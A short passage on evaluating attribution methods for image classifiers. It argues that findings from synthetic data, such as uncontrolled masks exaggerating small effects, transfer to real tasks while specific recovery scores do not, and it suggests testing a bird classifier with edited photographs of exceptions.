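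Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding from synthetic data to hold on a real task that shares the mechanism behind it, though they warn that accuracy may be lower on real data. The finding that uncontrolled masks exaggerate small effects should therefore transfer, because masks disturb ordinary networks too, but a recovery score of 0.89 should not, because it depends on the size of the disturbance and the choice of planted shares. Hesse and colleagues also recommend using their synthetic birds alongside tests on natural images. For a classifier of real birds, that could mean taking or editing photographs to get a few hundred exceptions, such as red-winged birds away from marshes, and checking whether the method's estimate predicts how the classifier's score changes.
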